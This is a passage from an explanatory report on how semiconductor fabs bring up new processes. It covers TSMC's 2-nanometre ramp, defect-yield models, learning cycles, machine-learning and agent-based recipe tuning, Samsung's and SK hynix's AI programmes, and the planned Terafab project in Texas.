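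TSMC needed its tools in Hsinchu early for risk production, in which a fab runs wafers before the process is fully qualified. This usually starts about a year before volume production, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*. An early schedule in AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* had risk production of N2 starting in late 2024 and volume production towards the end of 2025. TSMC met the second date, which had been forecast about three years ahead.

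Sales came later still. N2 did not appear in TSMC's revenue breakdown for the first quarter of 2026. TSMC reported in July that N2's share reached 3 percent in the second quarter, and it rose to 8 percent in the third, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026). A wafer that starts in December and takes four months comes out in April, so a gap of a quarter or two between starting production and recording sales is normal.

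TSMC plans to build 280,000 square metres of cleanroom at its Kaohsiung site in five phases, according to its March 2025 release. That is about six times as much as at Kumamoto's first fab. Figures for monthly output come only from press reports. Clarke, in *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production*, gave a target of 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, gives 90,000, while Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) gives 120,000. Even the lower figure would mean tripling output in a year.

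### How defects determine yield

The simplest model of yield is

Y = exp(−AD),

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other. A chip then collects AD defects on average, and exp(−AD) is the chance that it collects none.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Working 8 cm² chips per wafer |
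|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 percent | 2 percent | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82 percent | 20 percent | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90 percent | 45 percent | 29 |

A phone processor measures about 1 square centimetre, and the largest AI chips measure nearly 8. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 640 of the small chips or 65 of the large ones. Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre gives a fab about 50% more working phone chips from the same wafers, but 24 times as many working large AI chips. At $30,000 a wafer, the wafer cost per working large chip falls from about $25,000 to $1,000.

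A process can therefore be good enough for phones long before it is good enough for large AI chips. This is one reason chipmakers like to start a new process with small chips. Taiwan News named Apple and AMD as the likely first customers for N2. Apple needs phone processors, and AMD assembles many of its large processors from several small chips.

A yield figure is hard to interpret without the size of the chip. Clarke wrote in spring 2025 that N2 yields had reportedly reached 60 to 70 percent. That would imply 0.4 to 0.5 defects per square centimetre if the chip measured 1 square centimetre, but 5 to 7 if it was a memory test chip of 7 square millimetres. At that higher density, almost no phone processors would work.

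Wei said in July 2026 that a 256-megabit SRAM made on A14, TSMC's next process, had reached a yield of close to 90 percent, about two years before volume production. That much SRAM would cover about 7 square millimetres at the density of TSMC's 2-nanometre memory, roughly 38 megabits per square millimetre. For that area and yield, the model gives about 1.5 defects per square centimetre, which implies a yield of only 22 percent for a phone processor. The real yield could be well above that, because memory is packed more tightly than most other circuits and so is more sensitive to defects. It could also be well below, because the SRAM may have spare rows that replace faulty ones.

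### Where the model fails

Defects tend to cluster. Five particles spread over the wafer can ruin five chips, but five that fall on the same chip ruin only one, so the simple model is too pessimistic about large chips. Engineers often use this formula instead:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α),

where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2 and 0.5 defects per square centimetre, an 8 cm² chip has a yield of 11 percent instead of 2.

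Some faults are not caused by random defects. If a certain pattern prints badly near the edge of the wafer, every chip there that contains it may fail, however small the chip is. If such faults ruin 30 percent of the chips, removing every particle from the fab cannot raise the yield above 70 percent. Other chips have no defect but run too slowly or use too much power to sell at full price.

Designers can also make a chip that tolerates defects. Suppose an 8 cm² chip has 16 identical blocks of 0.4 cm² each, and the company can sell it with up to two of them switched off. The remaining 1.6 cm² must have no defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², the company can sell 83 percent of these chips, although only 45 percent are free of defects. AI processors have many identical blocks, so their makers can start using a new process earlier than the simple model suggests.

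### Learning cycles

Engineers reduce defects through learning cycles, in which they change the process, run wafers, measure them and decide what to change next. Suppose some of the tiny holes that connect two layers of wiring do not reach the metal below. Engineers etch for longer and start new wafers. Four months later all the holes are deep enough, but some have become so wide that they touch a neighbouring wire. The engineers print smaller holes, and after another four months they find that the metal no longer fills them properly. They could not have found the filling problem at the start, because the smaller holes caused it.

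The fab keeps starting wafers during those months, so results come out every day. But each result is for a process that engineers chose four months earlier. Starting more wafers gives them more data without shortening that delay.

The table shows how many full cycles fit into a year, first counting only the wafers' time in the fab, then adding the time needed to measure the chips and decide on the next change.

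| Time in the fab | No time to measure and decide | One day | Two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 days | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 15 days | 24.3 | 22.8 | 12.6 |

If wafers take 120 days to process, cutting analysis from two weeks to one day adds only about a third of a trial cycle a year. If they take 15 days, the same cut nearly doubles the number of cycles. Faster analysis, whether by people or AI, therefore helps much more in a fab that has already shortened its wafer processing time.

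As a rough illustration, suppose each cycle of yield learning removes a quarter of the remaining defects. Getting from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per square centimetre then takes six cycles, or two years at 120 days per cycle, ten months at 50 days and three months at 15. The quarter is an invented figure, and progress in a real fab is much less regular because engineers usually fix the easiest faults first.

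TSMC probably gets more than three cycles a year, because chipmakers usually run development wafers as hot lots. Rapidus says a hot lot takes 50 days on an ordinary line, which would allow about seven cycles in a year of risk production. TSMC had also been running N2 test wafers in its research fab long before the Hsinchu fab opened.

### Testing many changes at once

Engineers can learn more from each cycle by testing several changes at once. Single-wafer tools make this easy because each of the 25 wafers in a lot can have different settings. Testing every combination of seven settings with two values each takes 128 wafers, or six lots, which a large fab can easily spare. A well-chosen set of eight combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each setting, as long as that effect doesn't depend much on the other settings.

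Testing every combination in parallel becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With two values per setting, 12 settings have 4,096 combinations and 20 have over a million. A process with more than a thousand steps has thousands of settings, so engineers still have to guess which ones matter. Parallel tests also don't help with problems nobody has thought of yet. If parallel testing doubled the share of defects removed in each cycle from a quarter to a half, the example above would need three cycles instead of six. At 120 days per cycle, that would still take about a year.

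A low yield also makes it hard to compare results. At 2 percent, a wafer gives about one working large chip, and engineers would need dozens of wafers to tell whether one setting was better than another. This is one reason they develop processes on memory chips. An SRAM test chip has many millions of identical cells, and engineers can locate a failed cell by its address.

### Partial runs and early measurements

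Engineers can learn much faster by running a wafer through only part of the process, which is called a short loop. To study one layer of wiring, for example, they can start with a blank wafer, make only that layer and test it for broken or touching wires. If 1,000 steps take 120 days, a loop of 50 steps takes six days at the same pace. Running one after another, engineers could complete about 60 of these loops in a year, compared with three full runs.

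Measuring wafers during a full run helps too. Tools check line widths and scan for particles after important steps, and electrical tests can begin once the first layers of wiring are in place. Suppose step 300 of 1,000 goes wrong. If engineers wait for the finished chip, they find the fault 84 days later. If an inspection tool catches it the next day, they can correct the process for the wafers behind it and stop spending money on the ones already ruined.

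Optical inspection tools can miss the smallest defects. Electron-beam tools can find them but are so slow that they usually scan only a small part of the wafer. Not every visible flaw makes a chip fail, so engineers still need to test finished chips to find out which flaws matter.

| Problem | When engineers can find it |
|---|---|
| Particles or lines of the wrong width | Within a day or so, by inspection |
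| Broken or touching wires in one layer | After a short loop of about a week |
| Transistors that change during later heating | Late in a full run |
| Cracks between layers, or a chip that is too slow | After a full run, sometimes only after packaging |
| A fault that affects one lot in 500 | At high volume |
| A tool that drifts after thousands of wafers | At high volume |
| A customer's design with an unusual pattern | When that design goes into production |

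Short loops mainly miss faults caused by interactions between steps. A layer of wiring may pass every test on a blank wafer and then crack when nine more layers pull on it.

Engineers need large numbers of wafers to find rare faults. If a fault affects one lot in 500, it has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in the 100 lots run on a development line. In a fab that starts 90,000 wafers, or 3,600 lots, a month, it would appear about seven times a month. Engineers can then look for what the bad lots have in common, such as a particular tool or a delivery of chemicals. So part of the learning can only happen during the ramp, when the fab has most of its tools and plenty of orders.

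New designs add to this work. N2 had four times as many customer tape-outs (finished designs sent to the fab) as the 3-nanometre process at the same stage, according to *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026). Each design may contain patterns the fab has not printed before, which gives engineers more chances to find weak points in the process but also more problems to solve at once.

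### Ramping up several fabs at once

*Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to ramp up five phases of its 2-nanometre fabs within the first year. The company keeps its newest process in Taiwan at first because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams, Wei said in April 2026.

A second fab gives engineers twice as many wafers to learn from and helps them find the causes of faults. If the same fault appears in both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, the process is probably the cause. If it appears in only one, engineers can look for a difference in that fab's tools or supplies. The comparison works only if the two fabs match closely, as Intel's did under Copy Exactly. Wafers still take just as long to pass through each fab, so with a 120-day cycle, each fab gets only three full cycles a year.

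TSMC says a shared system for manufacturing data and process control spreads what each fab learns. Shilov reports that yield improved faster for N2 than for the 3-nanometre process, and that TSMC moved N2 into production more quickly. TSMC hasn't published the yields behind this comparison, and shared learning is only one possible explanation. The larger number of wafers and experience with EUV scanners from earlier processes must also have helped.

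TSMC also says that AI-assisted tuning of tool settings has cut the time it needs to validate new tools and reach high-volume production by more than 20 percent. If this applied to its usual year from first tools to production, it would save about two and a half months. Kaohsiung still took about a year, but its process was new and might otherwise have taken longer, so the saving could be real even though it doesn't show in the dates.

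Expanding while a process is still immature is expensive, because the company pays for new tools and for wafers with fewer good chips. TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin fell by 1.3 points to 66.4 percent in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed to larger shipments of N2 chips. A company with smaller profits might have to wait for a better yield before expanding so quickly.

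### The slower 3-nanometre ramp

TSMC had a harder time with its 3-nanometre process, N3. In 2021 Wei admitted a delay of three to four months compared with the 5-nanometre schedule, and said the process and the customers' designs were very complicated. Wei planned to start volume production in the second half of 2022 but expected no revenue until early 2023, because the wafers took a long time to make. SemiAnalysis estimated that shipments would slip by about six months in total. It had also heard rumours of poor yields but could not confirm them.

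TSMC announced volume production of its 3-nanometre process, N3, "with good yields" on 29 December 2022. It had already planned a revised version, N3E, for a year later. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said N3E would have a better manufacturing window, which is the range of settings within which a step still works. If a line prints correctly only when the exposure is within 2 percent of the ideal, ordinary variation between tools will ruin some chips. Many of those chips would work if the process tolerated 4 percent, even with the same tools. Engineers can look for the best settings in repeated trials, but if the window is too narrow they may have to change the process itself.

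| | N3 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production starts | October-December 2022 | October-December 2025 |
| Share of wafer revenue three quarters later | 6 percent | 8 percent |
| TSMC's total revenue in that quarter | $17.3 billion | $46.7 billion |

N2 brought in roughly three and a half times as much revenue as N3 had at the same stage, using TSMC (2023) for N3's share and 2023 revenue. Much of the difference comes from N2's higher wafer prices and from weak demand during the chip industry's 2023 slump. Shilov's comparison of wafers, in which N2's first-year output is 45 percent above N3's, is a better guide.

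None of this made N2 arrive sooner. It came three years after N3, which had come about two and a half years after the 5-nanometre process. TSMC seems to have ramped up N2 more smoothly in part because it allowed more time to develop it.

N3 is now a mature process, so comparing it with N2 gives an estimate of how much of Hsinchu's time went on learning. TSMC is adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, where it already makes these chips. Global Semi Research expects tools to start arriving in the first quarter of 2027 and production to begin three to six months later, in late June at the earliest. That may be optimistic, because TSMC usually needs a year. Hsinchu took 19 to 21 months with N2, so the new process added at least seven months and possibly as many as 18. The Tainan fab would still need up to another year to reach its full output of 25,000 wafers a month.

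## Lam Research and Samsung: machine learning in place of trial wafers

TSMC and Rapidus had to wait weeks or months for each full trial of a new process, because only finished wafers showed whether a change had worked. If a computer could predict the results well enough, a fab could skip many of those trials. In 2023 Lam Research, an American toolmaker, ran the best-known test of machine learning for this work. Samsung and SK hynix have since started much larger programmes with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors.

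### The 2023 etching contest

A recipe is the list of settings for one step on one tool, such as gas flows, pressure, power and temperature. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared engineers and algorithms on the same task, finding a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings and had to meet six targets, including the hole's depth and width and the speed of etching.

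Lam held the contest on a simulator because real wafers would have been too expensive and too variable for a fair comparison. Players saw only the results, not how the simulator worked. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000 for the wafer and its measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for tool time.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. In 95 percent of their choices they changed only one or two settings. They all improved quickly at first, then slowed down as they tried to meet all six targets at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress.

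| Player | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Best engineer (the "expert") | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone | More than $105,000 in 287 of 300 runs; $739,000 in the one run that Lam allowed to continue |
| Expert, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

The $739,000 figure comes from a single run of an algorithm that was not the best of the three Lam tested, so it is a poor estimate of the usual cost. It does show that an algorithm working without help can be very expensive.

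### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a recipe

All three algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a method for experiments that are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. The algorithm tests a few recipes and measures how far each result is from the target. It then fits a statistical model that predicts this distance for every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses a formula to choose the recipe most worth testing next, then fits the model again with the new result and repeats.

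The best of Lam's algorithms modelled the results with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its predictions are therefore least certain far from any recipe it has tested. In simplified form, it gives each recipe the score

score = m − ks,

where m is the predicted distance from the target, s is the uncertainty and k sets how strongly the algorithm favours the unknown. It tests the recipe with the lowest score. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has 7 with an uncertainty of 4. If k is 1, the scores are 4 and 3, so the algorithm tests B although A looks better. If k is 0.25, the scores are 4.75 and 6, and it tests A.

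### Why the algorithms began badly

Each algorithm started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. An engineer already knows, for instance, that more oxygen thins the protective film that some etching gases leave on the walls of the hole. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 11 settings would take 2,048 recipes, so 32 covered very little of the possible range. When Lam tested 35,000 random recipes, only about one (0.003 percent) met the target. The first 32 results therefore gave the algorithm many examples of failure but very little information about which recipes to try next.

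In the combined method, the expert gave the algorithm the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. A random recipe within those ranges had a 0.27 percent chance of success, about 90 times higher than before the expert narrowed them. Lam tried five handover points. At the earliest, even the better algorithms beat the expert's cost in only just over 40 percent of runs. The total cost was lowest at the third point and rose after that, because the expert's extra trials cost money but gave the algorithm little useful information.

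The contest measured cost, and the time saved may have been much smaller. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one. At Lam's prices, the expert's $105,000 would pay for 84 recipes in 21 batches. If the expert had spent $20,000 on four batches before handing over to the algorithm, the remaining $32,000 of the combined method's cost would pay for 16 single-recipe batches, making 20 in all. At one batch a day, the combined method would halve the cost but save only one day. Bayesian optimisation can propose several recipes at once, so this drawback is fixable.

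### What one simulated step leaves out

Lam adjusted its simulator until it followed the trends in real data, but the simulator didn't reproduce real wafers exactly. The contest also gave everyone a fixed target, but engineers developing a new process don't know at first exactly what shape the hole should have. A hole that looks perfect may be hard for the next tool to fill with metal.

Keren Kanarik of Lam said in Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs* that the results should apply to steps with about a dozen settings and half a dozen targets, and to easier ones. Plasma etching and deposition make up about half of the process, so that could cover many steps, but only one at a time. A thousand steps with 11 settings each would have 11,000 settings and about 60 million pairs of settings that might affect each other. Most pairs don't matter, but engineers often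 find out which ones do only from wafers that have been through many steps.

Tuning a single etch was also never the slowest part of developing a process. Engineers can etch and measure a test wafer within about a day, while a full run through the process takes months. Cutting the cost of developing recipes helps most early on, when engineers have hundreds of steps to set up.

### Language models and newer optimisers

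*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gain on a similar etching problem. Its method found a recipe in five trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for the senior engineer. This comparison overstates the gain, because the method first trained a neural network on existing data about the process, and the five trials don't include the work of collecting that data. The trials also took place in a simulation, while the figures for Lam's method and the engineer came from the 2023 contest. The recipe it found made a hole 2,255.5 nanometres deep when the minimum was 2,250, which leaves little room for a real tool to drift.

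Language models could make a bigger difference, because they already contain some of the chemical knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) tested this outside chipmaking, on 24 categories of recipe. After five trials, a language model alone had the best result in 14 categories. After 20 trials, using the model to set up the search and Bayesian optimisation to carry it out beat the model alone in 20 categories. The language model was better at choosing which ingredients to vary and the optimiser was better at choosing the amounts, much as Lam's expert and algorithm had divided the work.

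Language models do worse when there are many settings to adjust. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a catalyst search with 25 variables and a limit of 160 experiments. A team of specialists found a more active catalyst than a language model did in either of its two attempts. The model tested too narrow a range of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only people noticed.

The closest tests to chipmaking involve deposition. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tune a simulated tool that grows a film one atomic layer at a time. The agents had to find how long to expose the wafer to each of two gases. They reported success in all but one run, and the average number of trials was usually between 5 and 26, depending on the process and the first guess. But the times they chose differed considerably from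 run to run. When GPT-5 started from a poor guess on one slow process, it settled on times that gave an average of only 86 percent of full growth. Both models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. However, the agents tuned only two settings, and an etching recipe has far more.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent wrote recipes for a real machine and needed very few real trials to correct them. It started from a laboratory's old calibration records, which were incomplete and partly out of date. The repeating layers of its first mirror were 20 percent off the intended thickness. After the agent corrected its recipe from measurements, the error fell to 2.26 percent, and a second correction brought it to 0.79 percent.

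So the 2023 result is no longer a good guide to how software performs without an expert, at least on small problems. None of these studies tested an agent on a complete chip process.

### Virtual metrology

A fab measures only some of its wafers because measuring tools are expensive and each measurement takes time. Virtual metrology estimates the missing measurements from sensor data. A deposition tool might record temperature, pressure and gas flow every second, and a model trained on measured wafers uses those readings to predict the film's thickness on unmeasured wafers.

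Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tested nine models on 3,622 wafer measurements from six production conditions. The best model's average error ranged from 35 to 69 percent of the standard deviation of the real measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an error of about 80 percent, so the model's error was 57 percent lower in the easiest condition and only 14 percent lower in the hardest. The errors for etching and thin-film deposition were near the top of the range, at 64 and 68 percent.

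Predictions can get much worse when production changes. In an earlier case described in the same paper, a model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34 when an etching line introduced a new product with the same recipe. This is a serious weakness in a new fab, where products, tools and recipes all change often.

In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues worked with engineers from Samsung to address this problem by correcting the model after every wafer. They used two sets of etching data and tested the models on the latest 60 percent of the wafers. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. Most of the models left unchanged during testing scored below zero. The model corrected after every wafer scored 0.96 on one set and 0.21 on the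 other.

The R² of 0.96 is less impressive than it seems, because the measurements in that set jumped to a new level partway through, and a model could score well just by following the jump. On an earlier, steadier stretch of the same data, the model's typical error was slightly smaller, but its R² was only 0.19. The model was also given the true measurement after each prediction, which a fab that measures only some of its wafers could not provide.

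Even so, virtual metrology could save some time in every run. If a wafer stops for 100 measurements and each takes two hours, including the queue, skipping half of them would save about four days out of a typical 120. Engineers would also notice a known kind of drift sooner, which could save many more wafers. They would still need enough real measurements to check the predictions.

### Simulating the physics

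Physical process simulation predicts results from their physical causes rather than from past sensor data. Lam's etching simulator turns the recipe into flows of ions and reactive gases, calculates how much of each reaches every point on the surface, and moves the surface back by the depth of material they would remove. It repeats this until the hole is deep enough. Other programs model deposition, heating, mechanical strain and the finished transistor.

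These calculations can be slow, so companies train neural networks on a limited number of detailed simulations to give approximate answers much faster. Some networks also learn from real measurements. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting etched shapes, cites an earlier network that predicted etching bias, the difference between the intended and etched widths, with an average error below 15 percent. For a bias of 10 nanometres, a 15 percent error would be 1.5 nanometres. That is accurate enough to reject bad recipes, but probably not to choose the final one for a leading-edge chip.

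Engineers can improve a simulation by fitting it to real wafers. Sandbox Semiconductor, which sells simulation software, told Semiconductor Engineering that it calibrates its etching models with 10 to 50 wafer runs, and that customers have developed processes up to eight times faster. The eightfold figure is the company's own claim about its best case.

### Samsung's programme with Nvidia

In October 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced that Samsung would build a data centre with more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to support chipmaking. Samsung said it would introduce the technology across its factories over the next few years. Samsung (2026) described the software in more detail in March 2026.

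The best-known result is a 20-fold speed-up in computing mask corrections. Light spreads as it passes through a lithography tool, so corners print rounded and neighbouring lines affect each other. Engineers compensate by distorting the shapes on the mask until the pattern prints correctly. Correcting the mask for a whole chip takes an enormous amount of computing, which Samsung has moved to Nvidia's processors.

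Faster mask computation shortens a full trial only slightly. Suppose computing the first masks takes five days, making them takes ten, and the wafers then spend 120 days in the fab. Making the computation 20 times faster cuts the total from 135 days to about 130. The saving can be even smaller, because the fab can compute later masks while it builds the first layers, and a trial that changes only a gas flow needs no new mask.

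Engineers also have to write the rules that tell the software how to correct difficult patterns, and an AI agent could speed that up. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten trials on each of 20 small layouts from a free 45-nanometre design kit. In simulated printing, the agent cut the worst error from 20.2 nanometres to 10.5 on average. Bayesian optimisation, which could adjust only general settings, reached 19.8. The agent could also add rules for particular patterns, but six other language-model agents that could make the same changes reached 17 to 19 nanometres, so much of the gain must have come from this agent's better tools and records.

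Samsung's fab digital twin is a computer model of a plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, linked to the software that runs production there. Staff can use it to monitor the plant, predict problems and test a new production plan before adopting it. Its agents respond to tool alarms, detect defects and recommend how to investigate poor yield.

TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking* reports that Samsung also requires suppliers to include AI agents in new tools. It also cites a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung's memory division had cut the time to update design kits after a process change by more than 95 percent. The table shows how each part of the programme might affect the opening of a new fab.

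| Part of the programme | What it speeds up | Published gain | On the critical path to production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask correction | Computing before the masks are made | 20 times faster | Only for the first masks of a trial or product |
| Fab digital twin | Planning transport, maintenance and production | None | Only if it prevents an error that would delay the opening |
| Agents for tool faults | Diagnosis and repair | Faster recovery, according to Samsung | Mostly not; breakdowns matter more in the ramp |
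| Agents for defects and yield | Finding causes between trials | None | Yes for a new process, but wafer processing takes longer |
| Design-kit updates | Preparing rules and models for chip designers | Over 95 percent less time | Sometimes, if customers are waiting to finish designs |

The design kit may be the most useful of these for a contract chipmaker, as Rapidus's delayed kit suggests. But a kit has to describe transistors the fab can make, so faster software cannot complete it before the manufacturing process stops changing.

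Samsung also says AI has halved the time it takes to design some circuits. That helps a customer get a chip sooner, but it doesn't open a fab sooner. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) similarly argues that a tool can produce a chip design much faster without shortening the whole project, because people still have to check the design and wait for the chip to be made and tested.

### SK hynix's programme

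The memory maker SK hynix has similar plans. On the same day as Samsung's announcement, Nvidia (2025) announced separately that SK hynix's parent, SK Group, would also build a data centre with more than 50,000 processors and complete the first phase by late 2027. Nvidia said digital twins of SK hynix's fabs would lead to "faster production ramp-up" but gave no figure. Nvidia and SK hynix widened their partnership in June 2026 to include work on speeding up chip design and manufacturing, according to Davison (2026) in *Nvidia partners with SK hynix on memory for AI factories*.

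SK hynix has published more about physical simulation than Samsung has. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*, reports that the company has built an AI model to predict etched shapes, so that engineers can try conditions on a computer and make fewer real wafers. The article doesn't give a figure for the reduction. Its headline figure, a speed-up of more than 30 times, is for a different calculation, of heat and mechanical strain across a whole chip. The baseline was an ordinary processor running 32 tasks at once, so part of the speed-up comes from much more powerful hardware.

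TrendForce says SK hynix is testing AI agents on its back-end lines in Cheongju, where it packages and tests finished chips. SK hynix expects to finish the trial by the end of 2026 and wants autonomous factories by 2030. Packaging is a sensible place to start because a mistake there is less likely to stop the wafer fab. But even from a successful trial, the company would learn little about how to bring up a new wafer process.

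SK hynix has an immediate reason to use AI in its existing factories. One of its executives said that building fabs alone could not meet the demand for memory. If better control produced 5 percent more good chips from the same tools, SK hynix could sell the extra chips without waiting for another cleanroom.

### Whether simulation could replace most trial wafers

Lam's contest is a good argument for simulation. Each simulated etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, so a hundred such computers could try 35,000 random recipes in about two and a half days, enough to find roughly one that works. If the simulator matched reality, a company could develop the step without an expert or a clever algorithm and use real wafers only to confirm the result.

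Lam wants to extend this to the whole process. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Joseph Ervin of Lam describes "virtual silicon", a model that follows a chip's structure through every deposition, etch and clean. Engineers could then look for several causes of low yield at once instead of fixing them one by one. In the same article, Laura Matz of the materials company Merck says that, by initial estimates, algorithms for improving results on the wafer could halve the number of wafers needed.

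Halving the number of wafers saves time only if the simulation lets engineers skip whole runs. In the earlier yield-learning example, solving half the problems on a computer first would cut two years of runs to one. That would be a far larger gain than anyone has shown from faster mask correction or better scheduling.

The main argument for real wafers is that they can reveal faults nobody has thought to simulate. A model can include a known reaction between two gases, but not an unexpected residue that makes a film peel off 200 steps later. Matz says it isn't clear whether a new material works until a wafer has been fully processed. Engineers also have the least data on the parts of a leading-edge process that change most. Kim Jeong-hwan of SK hynix points out that new tools and materials arrive with each year's products, so a model stays accurate for a shorter time than in other industries.

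Semiconductor Engineering describes a well-controlled fab where yield fell and the cause could have been in any of ten steps, with thousands of sensors on each tool. Machine learning traced the problem to one etcher, where a sealing ring fitted incorrectly during maintenance was letting gas leak into the chamber. AI made the search much faster, but the engineers began it only because real chips had failed. A simulation of a correctly assembled tool would not have revealed the leak.

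Yanguas-Gil (2026) also warns, in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, that contamination or poor yield from one step can spread through many later ones before anyone detects it. A wrong recipe from an AI agent could therefore ruin months of work, so fabs will want to test the agent's suggestions on a few wafers first.

Simulation could probably replace most of the wafers that engineers use to tune single steps. It is less likely to replace most full runs of a new process, because those runs reveal unexpected problems. A mature process needs few trial runs in a new fab, so simulation would save less time there.

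### Evidence of shorter ramps

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison showing that these tools shortened the ramp of a whole fab. Samsung, SK hynix and Nvidia have published figures only for parts of the work. Matz says that speeding up one step of materials development saves no significant time if the next step stays slow.

TSMC has come closest. It says AI-assisted tuning cut the time for validating tools and reaching high-volume production by more than 20 percent. Those steps take up much more of the schedule than mask calculation does. But the figure is TSMC's own, and the company has not said which fabs it compared or how similar their processes were.

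The dates of recent fabs don't show whether automation shortens the build. Samsung's Taylor fab slipped from 2026 to 2027 after the programme with Nvidia began, but Samsung was still installing tools and bringing in a new process there, and the published digital twin is of Pyeongtaek, not Taylor. SK hynix's quick start at M15X isn't evidence either, because the cleanroom there opened in October 2025, the same month Nvidia announced the programme.

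## Terafab: a newcomer's attempt to build faster

Elon Musk's companies want to build a leading-edge fab in Texas in a little over two years, although none of them has run one. The project, called Terafab, is at a much earlier stage than Rapidus, the other newcomer, and most public information about it is about plans.

### From Austin to Grimes County

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2026 | Musk announces Terafab as a joint venture of Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX | Done |
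| April 2026 | Intel joins, and construction of a research fab starts in Austin | Done |
| 15 June 2026 | A state official recommends a tax limit for the first phase in Grimes County | Done |
| 14 July 2026 | Two school districts approve eight tax agreements | Done |
| 6 August 2026 | The companies and the governor confirm the Grimes County site | Done |
| 13 August 2026 | Musk breaks ground in Grimes County | Reported by one outlet |
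| By October 2026 | Terafab starts ordering tools | Reported |
| May-June 2027 | First working test chip, in Austin | Target |
| July-December 2028 | Volume production in Grimes County | Target |

Terafab was first planned for Austin alone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it would make 2-nanometre chips next to Tesla's car factory, and Manufacturing Dive (2026) described two fabs there. Austin now has only the research fab, and volume production has moved to land around the Gibbons Creek Reservoir, about 130 miles east. Tesla said the research fab broke ground in April, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Q2 Earnings* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. The trade publication I-Connect007 also reports that it broke ground earlier in the year. Basenor's *Terafab at Giga Texas* describes drone footage of an excavation with the first ground piers in place.

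The start date in Grimes County is less certain because it comes only from WOAI's *Elon Musk Breaks Ground on Massive Semiconductor Plant Northwest of Houston* (2026). The approvals in the table concern taxes, not construction. Strategic Partnerships values the eight school tax agreements at $1.66 billion. The fab will presumably also need an air permit, as TSMC's third Arizona fab did.

The published costs differ because they cover different amounts of building. A public notice in May put the cost at $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with later phases. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) gives a cost of more than $16.8 billion for the first phase, with 3,000 jobs. Exyte puts the cost of one big fab at over $20 billion, so the first phase is probably no larger than an ordinary leading-edge fab.

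The finished site would have 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres) of floor space, about 40 times as much as TSMC's first Kumamoto fab. According to state documents, construction of the second phase would run from 2029 to 2031 and of the fourth from 2035 to 2036. The company wrote in its application that it will decide after each phase whether to build the next.

Intel's role has become slightly clearer. In May, SpaceX's share prospectus described only a "general framework" with Tesla and Intel. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), Intel's chief executive confirmed in October that Terafab would license 14A, the process that follows 18A, and that Musk's team would build and run the fab. The same article reports that TSMC would not license a process but might help to build and maintain the fab in return for renting capacity. *Musk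 rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Musk suggested a "sublease" of cleanroom space instead of a takeover.

### How fast the schedule is

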